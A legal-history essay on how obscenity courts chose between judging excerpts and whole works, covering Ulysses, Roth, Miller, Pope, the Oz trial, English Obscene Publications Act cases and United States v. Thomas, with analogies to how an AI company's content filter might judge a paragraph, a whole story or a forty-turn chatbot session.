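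In 1918, the New York court that later convicted Anderson and Heap acquitted Halsey, who had been charged for selling *Mademoiselle de Maupin*. Gillers considers that novel far more daring than the "Nausicaa" pages, which suggests that greater tolerance was not the only reason *Ulysses* was cleared in 1933. But *Maupin* was a complete and famous French novel, so its reputation may have helped as much as its completeness.

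Augustus Hand's opinion is better evidence than the two trials of how much it matters whether a court judges excerpts or the whole work. He found many passages obscene but not the book as a whole, and the text, law, judge, year and book's reputation were the same for both findings. He weakened the contrast slightly by adding that even Molly's monologue is more sad than lustful. Still, because he conceded that many passages were obscene, he would have had to condemn the book under the excerpt rule.

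### Length and reputation

Hand gave the "portentous length" of *Ulysses* as one of his reasons for clearing it. Manton's thirty-three pages are about 4 percent of a book of some 765 pages, but they would be a third of a hundred-page novella. Adding innocent pages helps an author if a judge goes by the share of the book that is obscene, whereas under the excerpt rule extra pages can only hurt. The relevance test limits this advantage of length, because an author who pads out a pornographic story with sermons still has to explain why the sex is there. But the test doesn't help short works. Gillers points out that a painting is not submerged in anything larger than itself.

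Even for a long book, judging smaller parts separately could change the result. Sixteen of Manton's thirty-three pages come after page 718, most of them in Molly's monologue. A judge who ruled on each chapter might have cleared most of *Ulysses* and condemned the end.

The book's reputation helped it even before it counted as evidence. Woolsey wrote that the novel's standing in the literary world "warranted my taking such time" over it. An equally good novel by an unknown writer might not have got such a patient reader. Random House also gathered evidence of the book's standing. According to the Morgan Library & Museum's *Judge Woolsey's Book Review*, Cerf wrote to critics, clergymen, teachers and libraries for their opinions, and his lawyers used the replies.

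Joyce had such support in 1933 because people had been reading the Paris edition for eleven years. If every country had suppressed *Ulysses*, few critics could have praised it. The dominant-effect test therefore risks giving new books less protection than books that have already escaped censorship. Hand left some room for new work by treating reputation only as persuasive evidence. He doubted that *Ulysses* would last as a great book but still cleared it, warning that courts had once condemned Byron and Shelley.

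### The cost of reading the whole

Woolsey spent his summer vacation on *Ulysses*, and Time's *The Press* reported that after the hearing he still wanted more time to decide. He thought a jury trial would have been almost impossible because the book was so long and difficult. A customs officer who read it once at two minutes a page would need about twenty-five hours, more than half a working week. Martin Conboy, the federal prosecutor who handled the appeal, complained to the Justice Department that customs and postal officials would find the new rule extremely difficult to apply. His complaint was reasonable, because officials could no longer seize a book as soon as they found a bad page. The Customs Bureau itself did not want to take the case further, and the government let the ruling stand.

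Lack of time was not the only obstacle to reading the whole work. In 1921 the judges adjourned for a week to read the magazine, and Quinn was sure that two of the three would not read it, although the instalment was only sixteen pages long. Quinn was not impartial, since he had called all three judges stupid. But at the appeal in 1934, according to Linder, Learned Hand asked Conboy whether the court should read the book, and Conboy said no, offered "a generous sampling" instead, and read out twenty-five passages.

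A whole-work rule therefore depends on someone supplying the whole work and someone being willing to read it. Ernst supplied it by getting the complete novel into the government's complaint. When an AI company's filter receives one paragraph of a long story, it has even less context than Conboy's sampling provided. To test for relevance, the company has to give the filter the rest of the story, or at least the user's account of what the story is about.

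## Miller v. California and the search for the right community

Some American courts used the Hicklin test until the US Supreme Court rejected it in *Roth v. United States* (1957). Jurors then had to apply "community standards", but the Court did not say which community's. The justices argued about that until *Miller v. California* (1973).

### How Roth replaced the susceptible reader

Samuel Roth published and sold books, photographs and magazines in New York, and a jury convicted him of mailing obscene advertisements and an obscene book. The Court heard his appeal together with that of Alberts, a mail-order dealer in Los Angeles. Both men argued that the Constitution protected their material whether or not it was obscene, and neither asked the justices to decide if it was. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, answered that the First Amendment protects any idea with "even the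 slightest redeeming social importance", and that obscenity has none.

Anything that met the definition of obscenity therefore lost its constitutional protection. Brennan rejected the Hicklin test because it could catch serious treatments of sex. He adopted a test that several lower courts, including those in the *Ulysses* case, had already used. A jury had to decide whether the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that "the dominant theme of the material taken as a whole" appealed to prurient interest.

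The average-person standard replaced Cockburn's susceptible reader, but also excluded the reader whom nothing could shock. The judge at Roth's trial had told jurors not to go by the young, the "highly prudish", the scientific or the worldly. Standards had to be contemporary, so a book could become lawful as attitudes changed. The phrase "dominant theme" was close to Augustus Hand's "dominant effect" and ruled out a trial on marked passages like Bennett's.

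Brennan defined *prurient* in two ways and treated them as equivalent. He said that prurient material tends to excite lustful thoughts, and also, borrowing from a draft model criminal code, that it appeals to "a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex, or excretion". Justice John Harlan pointed out that the code's drafters had rejected the lustful-thoughts definition because society tolerates a lot of erotic interest in literature, advertising and art. An ordinary love story might excite lustful thoughts without appealing to anything morbid. Justice William Douglas argued that a test based on thoughts did not prove any harm. He cited an old questionnaire that asked women graduates what they found most sexually stimulating. Of 409 replies, 218 said "man" and 95 said books.

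The Court upheld both convictions. Alberts had complained that his trial judge did not read all the material, but the justices refused to consider this because it fell outside the questions he had raised on appeal. The Court therefore announced a whole-work rule in the same decision that upheld a conviction by a judge who may not have read any of the works in full.

### One nation or many communities

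As early as 1957, Harlan noted that a New York court had found Edmund Wilson's *Memoirs of Hecate County* obscene, while a California bookseller had been acquitted of selling it. He could accept such differences between states because if one state banned a borderline book, people in the next could still read it and make up their own minds, whereas a federal ban would deprive everyone.

The dispute became public in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, and a court fined him $2,500 for showing *The Lovers*, a French film about a bored wife who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. The state's objections were almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. Six justices voted to reverse the conviction, but no more than two agreed on any explanation. Justice Arthur Goldberg called the scene "fragmentary and fleeting". Chief Justice Earl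 Warren, who dissented, quoted advertisements that promised "one of the longest and most sensuous love scenes" in the country. Justice Potter Stewart thought that states could ban only hard-core pornography. He did not try to define it, but wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that the film did not qualify.

Brennan, joined by Goldberg, argued for a national standard. He wrote that "it is, after all, a national Constitution we are expounding", and he saw no reason why the limits of free speech should vary by county. He thought Learned Hand's remark about the community's compromise between candour and shame referred to society at large, whose standards vary over time rather than from town to town. *The Lovers* had played in about a hundred large cities, two of them in Ohio, and Brennan argued that if the Court let one town convict an exhibitor, few sellers elsewhere would risk prison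 to find out whether their own town was more tolerant.

Warren replied that nobody could prove what the national standard was. The Supreme Court had not been able to state one, so it could hardly expect local courts to find one. He accepted that a work might be obscene in one place and lawful in another, because communities differ.

Warren's view prevailed in *Miller*, after his retirement. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the country was too big and too diverse for a single standard, and that jurors have always drawn on what they know of their own community. He did not think the Constitution required people in Maine or Mississippi to accept public displays that people in Las Vegas or New York tolerated. He also used Brennan's practical argument against a national standard, which he said would keep material out of places that would have accepted it.

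Both men were right about some cases. To see this on the scale of offensiveness introduced earlier, suppose four towns tolerate films scoring up to 30, 45, 60 and 80, and the national standard would be 55.

| Rule | Towns that can see a film scoring 50 | Towns that can see a film scoring 70 |
|---|---|---|
| National standard | Four | None |
| Local standards, and the distributor can choose towns | Two | One |
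| Local standards, and the distributor must serve every town or none | None | None |

Burger's point holds for the more explicit film as long as the distributor can choose where to show it. Brennan feared the result in the last row, where the strictest town decides for everyone. A cinema chain can usually avoid that result, but a website may not be able to, which is why the argument returned in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*.

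The "local" standard that the Supreme Court approved in *Miller* covered a whole state. The trial judge had told the jury to apply the standards of California, which had about twenty million people. The prosecution's expert on those standards was a police officer who had surveyed opinion across the state. If jurors could not imagine the average American's standards, they may not have found the average Californian's much easier to imagine.

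Local standards could decide a case only when the material was hard-core. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), which concerned the film *Carnal Knowledge*, Justice William Rehnquist explained that a picture of a woman's bare midriff would not be obscene even if every juror agreed that it was.

### What each part of Miller measures

By 1973 the Court needed an obscenity rule that a majority could support. Since 1967 it had often reversed convictions without an opinion when five justices, each applying a personal test, thought the material was protected. It had decided thirty-one cases this way, giving lower courts little guidance.

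Marvin Miller sent bulk mailings advertising sexual books and a film. One envelope of five brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. They had not asked for the brochures, and they complained to the police. The Supreme Court voted five to four for a new obscenity test and sent Miller's case back to the California court. According to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*, this decision and *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, issued the same day, remain the controlling precedents.

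A prosecutor has to prove all three parts of the test.

| Part | What the jury decides | Unit | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prurience | Whether the work appeals to a prurient interest in sex | The whole work | The average person, by community standards |
| Offensiveness | Whether it depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines | What the work depicts | The average person, by community standards |
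| Value | Whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The whole work | A reasonable person, since 1987 |

Burger listed the three parts of the test twice, and both times he left "taken as a whole" out of the offensiveness part, so a single explicit scene might satisfy it. Jurors can still consider how the author handles the scene, because the question is whether the work shows sex in an offensive *way*. But they do not have to find that such scenes dominate the book.

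This part looks like the excerpt rule, but it has a different effect. Let *P*(*w*) be the prurient appeal of work *w*, *V*(*w*) its value, and *o*(*p*) the offensiveness of passage *p*. Each part has its own threshold, and the work is obscene only if

*P*(*w*) > *t*₁, and the highest *o*(*p*) > *t*₂, and *V*(*w*) < *t*₃.

A prosecutor needs an offensive depiction to win a conviction under *Miller*, but the depiction alone is not enough. An AI company could use an output classifier in the same way. If the classifier found an explicit paragraph, the company would have the whole story reviewed for its purpose and value before deciding whether to block it.

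The value part of the Miller test replaced a much more protective rule. In *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), the Supreme Court had considered *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century novel narrated by a prostitute. Three justices said a state could ban a book only if it was "utterly without redeeming social value", so any value at all was enough to protect it. The Massachusetts court had found a little value in the novel and banned it anyway. CBLDF's *Obscenity Case Files* (2013), from a legal defence fund for comic books, quotes the three justices' reply that a court may not weigh a book's value against its prurient appeal.

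Burger objected that prosecutors could almost never prove a complete absence of value. Under his test, they had to prove only that the work lacked *serious* value. The difference matters most for a bad book with a few thoughtful pages, which *Memoirs* would have protected and *Miller* might not. Under both tests, value is a separate question, so a work with serious value is lawful however prurient and offensive it is.

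### Why value has a different audience

In 1983 detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from Richard Pope and Michael Morrison, who worked as attendants in two adult bookshops. The trial judges told the juries to judge the magazines' value by how ordinary adults across Illinois would see them. The Supreme Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that this was a mistake. Justice Byron White wrote that a work's value does not vary with its local popularity. Jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it, even if most people would not.

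The standards differ because the parts of the test measure different things. Prurience and offensiveness are reactions, so whether something offends a town depends on the people who live there. Value concerns what a work contributes to art, science or public debate. The First Amendment protects unpopular contributions, so a majority that disliked a book's ideas could defeat that protection if it also judged the book's value.

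The split also answers Judge Manton's complaint that literary people should not set the standard for everybody. Under *Pope*, the literary editor whom Woolsey consulted about *Ulysses* would be a poor guide to what arouses or offends the public but a good witness on the novel's literary value. A company could divide its questions the same way, letting ordinary raters judge how shocking a story is and people who know fiction judge its merit.

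Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but doubted that the new standard could work. He observed that accomplished people had found art in a copy of a soup can, and that reasoning has little to do with taste. The "reasonable man" would therefore have to become a "man of tolerably good taste", whom nobody could define. Scalia thought fair decisions might be possible in easy cases but not in the ones that mattered.

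Justice John Paul Stevens thought the standard gave too little protection because White had not told jurors what to do when reasonable people disagreed about art. A juror might well decide that the many who saw nothing in a book were more reasonable than the few who admired it. Stevens would have protected a work if *some* reasonable people could find serious value in it. Scalia replied that some always could. Justice Harry Blackmun read White's opinion as already protecting a work that only a minority of reasonable people valued. If Blackmun was right, the majority's rule was close to the one Stevens wanted, but White did not state it that clearly.

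The Court sent the two attendants' cases back to Illinois, where judges could uphold the convictions if no rational juror could have found value in the magazines.

### Matching the audience to the material

The average-person standard is hard to apply to material that most people would never want. Edward Mishkin published cheap paperbacks about whipping, fetishism and homosexuality, and told his writers to make the sex strong and unusual. He argued that some of the books would only disgust the average person, and so could not appeal to that person's prurient interest. If he had won, publishers could have escaped the law by making their books more disgusting.

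In *Mishkin v. New York* (1966), the Court held that when a publisher designs material for a clearly defined "deviant" group and sells it mainly to that group, jurors should consider its appeal to the group's members rather than to the average person. Justice Brennan explained that *Roth* had referred to the average person only to reject *Hicklin*'s focus on the most susceptible person.

This closed an obvious loophole, but it was hard on minorities. A book for gay readers could count as prurient because gay readers enjoyed it and as offensive because the rest of the community did not, so its publisher had to satisfy two audiences that might want opposite things.

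The Court had already read a broader version of this idea in *Censorship of Obscenity*, where Lockhart and McClure (1960) distinguished *constant* from *variable* obscenity. Under the constant concept, which they thought the Court was then applying, a work is either obscene or not, whoever receives it, and hard-core pornography is the model. They preferred the variable concept, under which whether a work is obscene depends on its primary audience and the nature of its appeal to that audience.

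A single standard for all readers either lets through material that may harm children or denies adults books they are entitled to read. A variable standard treats the two audiences separately, as Cockburn had done with illustrated medical books. The Court later used one for sales to minors in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968).

Publishers do not fully control who reads their work. A book written for doctors ends up in second-hand shops, and a court then has to decide whether doctors are still its primary audience. *Mishkin* cited Lockhart and McClure but accepted only part of their approach. Brennan required a group more specific than "sexually immature persons", since a group that vague could have made the susceptible reader the standard again. A chatbot company has an advantage over a publisher because it can sometimes learn about the individual user.

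The "average person" standard depends on whom jurors include in the average. The judge at Roth's trial had told jurors to consider the whole community, "men, women and children". The Supreme Court let that instruction stand in 1957, though in the same year it struck down a Michigan law that limited adults to books fit for children. The Court settled the question in *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), holding that jurors must leave children out but may count unusually sensitive adults along with everyone else.

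For example, suppose that 95 out of 100 adults would score a book at 40 for offensiveness, the five most sensitive would score it at 90, and a book fails if its average is above 50. The average is 42.5, compared with 40 without the sensitive adults, so the book passes either way. If jurors also count thirty children who would score it at 90, the average rises to about 53 and the book fails, although no adult has changed their opinion.

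### What surrounds the text

If jurors must judge a whole work, an author might try to save an obscene one by adding something respectable. The best-known warning against this is in *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), where the Court said that a quotation from Voltaire at the front of an obscene book would not redeem it. The Court repeated the line in *Miller* a year later. The addition has to contribute to the book, as Augustus Hand's test of relevance would also require.

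But the Court ruled for the defendant in *Kois*. Wisconsin had convicted John Kois, who published an underground newspaper, over two small photographs of a naked couple and a frank poem about sex. The Court found the photographs reasonably related to the article they illustrated, which was about the arrest of one of the paper's photographers. The poem appeared among other poems, which helped persuade the justices that it was an attempt at serious art. The Court therefore cleared both the photographs and the poem because of their real context, even though it ruled out token context in the same decision.

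Context from outside the text can also count against a work. Ralph Ginzburg published a newsletter, an expensive magazine called *EROS*, and *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*, a woman's account of her sexual life. He applied to mail *EROS* from the Pennsylvania villages of Intercourse and Blue Ball. When their post offices could not handle the volume, he mailed several million circulars for *EROS* and the newsletter from Middlesex, New Jersey. The advertisements promised a refund if postal censors stopped delivery.

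In *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), the prosecution assumed that the publications might not be obscene on their own. The Court upheld the convictions anyway, because in a close case the way a seller promotes a work can show that it is obscene. Brennan reasoned that a buyer who expects erotica "looks for titillation, not for saving intellectual content". He also thought that Ginzburg's advertisements showed his claims of social value to be an excuse made for court. The *Handbook*'s author had earlier sold over 12,000 copies to people on medical and psychiatric mailing lists, and the government conceded that it would not have prosecuted Ginzburg for selling only to doctors.

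The trial judge had found only four of the fifteen articles in *EROS* offensive, and believed Ginzburg had included the others to shield them. The Supreme Court accepted this, and stressed that it was condemning the magazine as a whole and not any particular article. The eleven harmless articles therefore did not help Ginzburg. Detecting padding in this way requires evidence of the publisher's purpose, which a page count does not provide.

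The ruling can also punish sellers for describing their goods honestly. In *Pope*, Stevens repeated his objection from ten years earlier that a sign saying a shop sells sexual material warns away people who would hate it, so the law should encourage such signs. Brennan's approach is easier to defend for the *Handbook*, which Ginzburg promoted to the general public for its sexual content, than for a seller who simply describes the goods. The Court protected *Fanny Hill* on the same day it decided *Ginzburg*, but added that a seller who exploited the novel purely for its prurient appeal might lose that protection.

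### Words without pictures

Most of these cases involved pictures or film, but *Kaplan v. California* (1973), decided on the same day as *Miller*, involved only prose. The owner of the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore in Los Angeles had sold an undercover officer a novel called *Suite 69*, which had a plain cover and no illustrations. Burger agreed that books have a special place among protected forms of expression, but held that a written description of sex could still be obscene.

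Burger remarked that a reader could sample every fifth, tenth or twentieth page of *Suite 69* and always find the same thing. This is a sound way to use excerpts. If only half of a book's pages were explicit, the chance that ten pages picked at random would all be explicit would be one in 1,024. A reader can therefore learn a good deal about the whole book from ten random pages, but very little about the rest of it from ten that a prosecutor selected.

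Text without images can still be legally obscene. In *United States v. Arthur* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for written stories about the sexual abuse of children that the defendant had published on his website. Someone who distributes a chatbot's fiction cannot assume it is exempt from obscenity law just because it contains no images.

### Brennan's change of mind

Brennan had written the main opinions in *Roth*, *Jacobellis*, *Memoirs*, *Mishkin* and *Ginzburg*, but by 1973 he had concluded that the effort to define obscenity had failed. In his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, which Stewart and Justice Thurgood Marshall joined, he argued that no court or legislature could define it clearly enough. Sellers could not tell in advance what was criminal, he reasoned, and frightened ones would drop lawful material as well. The vagueness also burdened the courts,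 because nobody could be certain that a work was obscene until five justices had reviewed it and agreed that it was. He would have let states keep such material from children and unwilling adults, but not ban its sale to adults who wanted it.

Evidence from Lockhart and McClure supports his point about frightened sellers. They report that after a jury convicted Cincinnati's main magazine wholesaler in 1958 over fourteen titles, he stopped distributing ten others that the verdict did not cover, including *Playboy*. The director of the public library would not take a copy of *Lolita* even as a gift.

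Burger answered that the law has never required perfect precision, and that juries disagree about other crimes too. He also found a gap in Brennan's position, since if nobody can define obscenity, a state cannot define what it is keeping from children or unwilling adults either. That is a good logical point, but a mistaken ban does more harm because it takes a book from everyone, whereas adults can still buy a book wrongly classed as unfit for children.

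The specific definitions that Burger required made the law somewhat clearer, since a seller could read a list of the acts that counted. They gave less help to someone who already sold explicit material and had to guess what a jury would find offensive or worthless. In *Pope*, Stevens noted that one of the two shops advertised the largest selection of adult merchandise in northern Illinois. Its clerk could reasonably have thought that the police would have closed it if the stock were illegal. By then at least five states, including Alaska and Vermont, had no obscenity statute for adults and punished only the supply of certain material to minors, which is roughly half of what Brennan had proposed.

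## The Oz trial: a novel is one work, a magazine is many

English law kept Cockburn's phrase "deprave and corrupt" long after American courts had dropped it. Until 1959 it also let prosecutors win by pointing to "purple passages", as lawyers called them. Robertson and Nicol (*Media Law*, 1992) mention a magistrate who condemned Radclyffe Hall's novel *The Well of Loneliness* in 1928 because one line implied that two women had spent the night together. In the 1950s, after prosecutors put several respectable publishers on trial, the Society of Authors lobbied for a new law. A parliamentary committee agreed that if courts applied the old approach consistently, the public could read Shakespeare and Chaucer only in expurgated editions.

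### Counting the items

Under section 1 of the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an article is obscene if its effect, "taken as a whole", tends to deprave and corrupt the people likely to read, see or hear it. An "article" can be a text, a picture, a sound recording or a film. If it "comprises two or more distinct items", one such item is enough to make the article obscene.

So a court has to count the items in a publication before it can judge them. Let *L* be the likely readers and *S*(*i*, *L*) the corrupting effect of item *i* on them. The publication is obscene if the highest *S*(*i*, *L*) over all its items is above the threshold *t*. A novel normally has only one item, so the test becomes the whole-work rule. For a magazine, the test is closer to the excerpt rule, although each excerpt is a complete article or cartoon rather than a page marked by a prosecutor. Under section 1, adding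 a thoughtful article therefore cannot stop a magazine from being obscene, though an extra chapter might do so for a novel.

The Act also changed what prosecutors had to prove. Lord Wilberforce explained in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Whyte* (1972) that courts used to decide whether a work was obscene in the ordinary sense and then presume that it corrupted people. The Act made the tendency to corrupt the test, so it did not cover material that merely shocked people, however many.

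Corruption does not have to be sexual, though. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Obscene communication and publication offences*, cite a 1965 ruling that a book describing the pleasant effects of drugs could be obscene, because readers might try the drugs. They think material that tends to induce violence could qualify too. The novelist's massacre chapter could therefore fall under the British law, even though no American prosecutor could charge it as obscene.

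Under the Act, a court considers a work's effect on its *likely reader*, rather than on Cockburn's most susceptible person or the average person of the Miller test. Robertson and Nicol explain that a court should judge a comic by its effect on children and a magazine from an adults-only shop by its effect on that shop's customers.

### The public good and *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Under section 4, a publisher can avoid conviction for publishing an obscene article by showing that publication is for the public good, in the interests of science, literature, art, learning or "other objects of general concern". Both sides may call experts on the article's merits. The prosecution must first prove obscenity beyond reasonable doubt, but the defence has to prove the public good only on the balance of probabilities.

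The jury then weighs how many readers the book would corrupt, how strongly and in what way, against its literary, sociological or ethical merit. Unlike an American jury under *Miller*, an English jury can find that a book has serious merit and still convict if it decides the merit does not outweigh the harm.

The first major test came in 1960, when prosecutors charged Penguin Books over D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel about an upper-class woman's affair with a gamekeeper. Mr Justice Byrne told the jurors to read it from cover to cover, "just as though you had bought it at a bookstall". Leading authorities on literature testified for the defence. Byrne would not let Penguin prove that equally obscene books were circulating freely, but he allowed evidence about other books to show the "climate of literature" in which to judge the novel.

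The jury acquitted Penguin. Since English juries give no reasons, nobody can tell whether the jurors thought the novel harmless or thought it harmful but worth publishing.

### The School Kids issue

*Oz* was an underground monthly that three Australians had started in London. About twenty pupils aged fifteen to eighteen helped compile its School Kids issue of May 1970. In the issue's best-known item, fifteen-year-old Vivian Berger put the head of Rupert Bear, a much-loved children's character, on a figure in a sexually explicit strip by the American cartoonist Robert Crumb.

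According to Clancy's *Our Legal Heritage*, the editors, Richard Neville, Jim Anderson and Felix Dennis, faced three counts of publishing or possessing obscene articles for gain under the 1959 Act, one of posting obscene articles under the Post Office Act, and one of conspiracy to corrupt public morals. The conspiracy charge carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

At the 1971 trial, the jurors spent most of the first day reading the magazine from cover to cover. Expert evidence for the defence took about twenty days. The comedian Marty Feldman testified that the Bible contained more obscenity than the magazine. The jury acquitted the editors of conspiracy but convicted them on the other four counts, and Judge Michael Argyle sentenced them to between nine and fifteen months in prison.

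The editors appealed in *R v Anderson*. Much of the issue was about schools, including articles on the education system and corporal punishment. According to Clancy, Lord Chief Justice Widgery called many of the items in *Oz* "wholly innocuous". But the Court of Appeal held that a magazine should be judged item by item, and that if one item was obscene, so was the whole magazine.

Widgery reasoned that a novelist cannot cut passages without destroying the theme of the book, whereas a magazine publisher has much more freedom over what to include. The editors of *Oz* could have dropped the Rupert strip and printed the article on corporal punishment unchanged.

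This is convincing for an ordinary magazine, but less so for an issue whose purpose was to show what schoolchildren would produce. Berger testified that he wanted to shock the older generation, and that pupils commonly passed such drawings around. Without the shocking items, the issue would have given a different picture of schoolchildren. Section 4 might have left some room for this argument, because its test is whether publishing "the article" is justified, with no mention of separate items.

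The item-by-item rule went against the editors, but they won on other grounds. Argyle had suggested to the jury that "obscene" could include what was repulsive, filthy, loathsome, indecent or lewd. The test under the 1959 Act is whether an article tends to deprave and corrupt, and an article can be all of those things without corrupting anyone. The Court of Appeal also found that he had not explained the *aversion* defence properly and had misdescribed the expert evidence for it. This defence is the argument that some material is so disgusting that it puts readers off what it depicts.

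The court therefore quashed the three convictions under the 1959 Act. The conviction for posting the magazine stood, because "obscene" had its ordinary meaning in the Post Office Act. The court also ruled that experts should not have testified on whether the magazine was obscene, as they had for many days of the trial.

### Which readers count, and how many

Any book with enough readers will harm a few of them. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in *R v Calder and Boyars* (1968), about Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, a novel with horrific scenes of violence and drug-taking. The publishers had sold 13,000 copies, and their lawyer worried that jurors might convict because the book would corrupt four or five buyers, less than 0.04 percent of the total.

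The court said that "persons" in section 1 could not mean any single reader, because almost anything may corrupt somebody. It could not mean most readers either, because Parliament can hardly have intended section 4 to excuse a book that corrupted the majority of them. The judges settled on a *significant proportion* of likely readers and left juries to decide what proportion was significant. They quashed the conviction mainly because the trial judge had not put the aversion defence to the jury.

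*Whyte* concerned booksellers whose main customers were regular buyers of pornography. The magistrates doubted that such men could become more depraved and dismissed the charges. A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. Wilberforce wrote that the Act also protects "the addict from feeding or increasing his addiction", and the Lords held that corruption could happen entirely in the mind.

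This is hard to reconcile with an earlier case, *R v Clayton and Halsey*, in which two experienced police officers bought photographs from a Soho bookshop. The officers testified that they had seen thousands of similar photographs and felt nothing, and the appeal judges quashed the sellers' convictions. A publisher could therefore escape conviction because the reader was bored by the material, but not because the reader was addicted to it.

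In *Whyte*, Lord Pearson warned against relying on proportions in every case. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 copies of a magazine, thirty of them (3 percent) to teenagers whom it would corrupt. If the shop sells 9,000 more copies to adults who would come to no harm, the share drops to 0.3 percent, but the same thirty teenagers still have the magazine. Pearson thought a seller should not gain immunity by making those extra sales. But judging by the number of people harmed has the opposite fault, since a book with a very large readership will eventually harm thirty people. Lord Cross tried to avoid both problems by saying that a significant proportion could be much less than half, as long as it was not negligible.

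How a publisher provides access to material also affects who is likely to see it. In *R v Perrin* (2002), a jury convicted a man over a free preview page on a pornographic website but acquitted him over two pages that only paying subscribers could open. The Court of Appeal thought the difference in access might explain the verdicts, because anyone with an internet connection, including a child, could have opened the preview.

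### Publication to one person

*R v GS* (2012) began when police found nine chat logs on a man's computer. In these online conversations, he and someone the police never identified shared explicit fantasies about the sexual abuse of children. The prosecution accepted that these were only fantasies. The trial judge compared the chat to two people talking alone in a room, called it revolting but not criminal, and stopped the case.

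The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, holding that sending a comment to one person publishes it and that "persons" in section 1 can mean one person. The jury should consider the effect on the recipient, on anyone else likely to read the comments, and on anyone the recipient could reasonably have been expected to pass them to. The judges pointed out that a sole reader might be a young child. Relying on *Whyte*, they added that it would not matter if this recipient already shared the defendant's tastes. They allowed a fresh trial.

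This is consistent with *Calder and Boyars*. Corrupting one reader was not enough there because that reader was one of thousands, but when there is only one reader, the proportion corrupted must be either zero or 100%.

The judgment is less clear about the unit. The man had not published the logs, so the prosecution relied on the comments he had sent and argued that they were corrupting when "taken together". On that argument, the unit was one side of a conversation, without the replies. Ormerod and Laird, however, say the prosecution treated each message as an article. The court did not have to choose, because the appeal was about the number of readers.

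Critics think the court stretched the Act to cover private talk. The legal scholar Gillespie points out that the Act covers sending "data stored electronically", and that some chat services never store the messages. Ormerod and Laird find this argument cogent. The Crown Prosecution Service told The Register (2012) that the Act applies to anything on the internet, "whether text, pictures or online chat".

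### Forty turns with a chatbot

Suppose the novelist with the massacre chapter spends an evening with a chatbot. The session has forty turns, each with a request and a reply.

| Turns | What the novelist asks for | How the distinct-items rule would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10, 12–20, 23–31 | The story, in order, with the massacre in turn 16 and the soldier's remorse from turn 23 | One work of 28 turns |
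| 11 | A soup recipe | A separate item |
| 21–22 | A letter to a landlord, then a shorter version | One separate item |
| 37–40 | Four unrelated jokes | Four separate items |
| 32 | How long someone can survive a stomach wound, to check turn 16 | Unclear |
| 33 | The massacre again, bloodier and without the soldier's thoughts | Unclear |
| 34–36 | A sex scene between two of the characters, which the novelist says is not for the book | Unclear |

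Widgery's reasoning suggests testing whether a piece belongs to a work by removing it and seeing whether the rest suffers. Without the massacre in turn 16, the soldier has nothing to regret, so that turn belongs with the other twenty-seven turns of the story. The novel loses nothing without the soup recipe in turn 11, and it is still one novel even though the recipe interrupts it. If the joke in turn 38 is vicious, a judge should consider it alone, and the novel's quality is no defence.

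A company that scored every turn separately would judge the massacre without considering the remorse. If it gave the whole session a single score, it might miss the vicious joke, which is only one turn in forty.

The removal test is less conclusive for the other five turns. The novel is complete without turn 33, which suggests that the turn is a separate item. Stripping out the soldier's thoughts also repeats what *The Confessional Unmasked* did to its Latin manuals. But the novelist may intend to replace turn 16 with the new version, which would make it part of the book, and the chatbot cannot determine whether that is the plan.

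The story would also work without turn 32, although the novelist is asking only because of the story. The best approach is probably to treat the answer as a separate item and use the novel as evidence of why the novelist wants it. The sex scene is also separate by the same test, but someone who has followed the two characters for twenty-eight turns will read it differently from someone who reads it on its own. The rule in *Anderson* does not settle how far one item may affect the reading of another.

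English courts have had similar trouble with films. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary of *R v Jonathan Goring* (1999), a trial judge was wrong to let jurors decide whether a film could be split into items, because both sides had treated it as a whole. Ormerod and Laird say that whether a film can be split is a question of law for the judge, and worry that splitting one encourages jurors to focus on purple passages again. A chatbot company cannot count on such agreement, because a user who wants a forbidden reply has good reason to say that everything is part of the novel.

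One obscene item makes a whole magazine obscene because the publisher sells all the items together. That part of the rule would make little sense for a chatbot, because the company can withhold an obscene joke without withholding a novel.

The likely readers can also differ between items in a session, whereas everyone who buys a magazine gets all of it. The novelist is the only certain reader of the session. If the context shows that the novel is for publication, its likely readers include people who buy war fiction. The landlord will read the letter, and perhaps only the novelist will see the jokes.

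## Ashcroft v. ACLU: one website, every community

Robert and Carleen Thomas ran a pornographic bulletin board from their home in Milpitas, California. A bulletin board was a computer that other computers could call by telephone, and theirs held about 14,000 image files. Robert had scanned pictures from magazines he bought in California adult bookshops. Anyone could call and read descriptions of the files, but only members could download them. To join, a person paid a fee and sent Robert a signed form with their age, address and telephone number.

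In July 1993 someone in western Tennessee complained to a postal inspector, David Dirmeyer, about Robert and Carleen Thomas's computer bulletin board. Dirmeyer joined the board under a false name for $55, took a call from Robert on an undercover number in Memphis, downloaded files there and ordered six videotapes. A Memphis jury judged the files by the standards of western Tennessee and convicted the couple. Robert was sentenced to 37 months and Carleen to 30.

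The couple lost their appeal to the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Thomas* (1996). They argued that Dirmeyer had brought the files into Tennessee, because he had made the call. The court answered that prosecutors may bring an obscenity case in any district from, through or into which the material moves, and that the local community's standards then apply. The couple also asked the court to define "community" by the connections people make online. Otherwise, they said, every bulletin board operator would have to censor material to suit the strictest place. The court saw no need for a new definition, because the couple knew they had a member in Memphis and could have refused passwords to people in strict districts.

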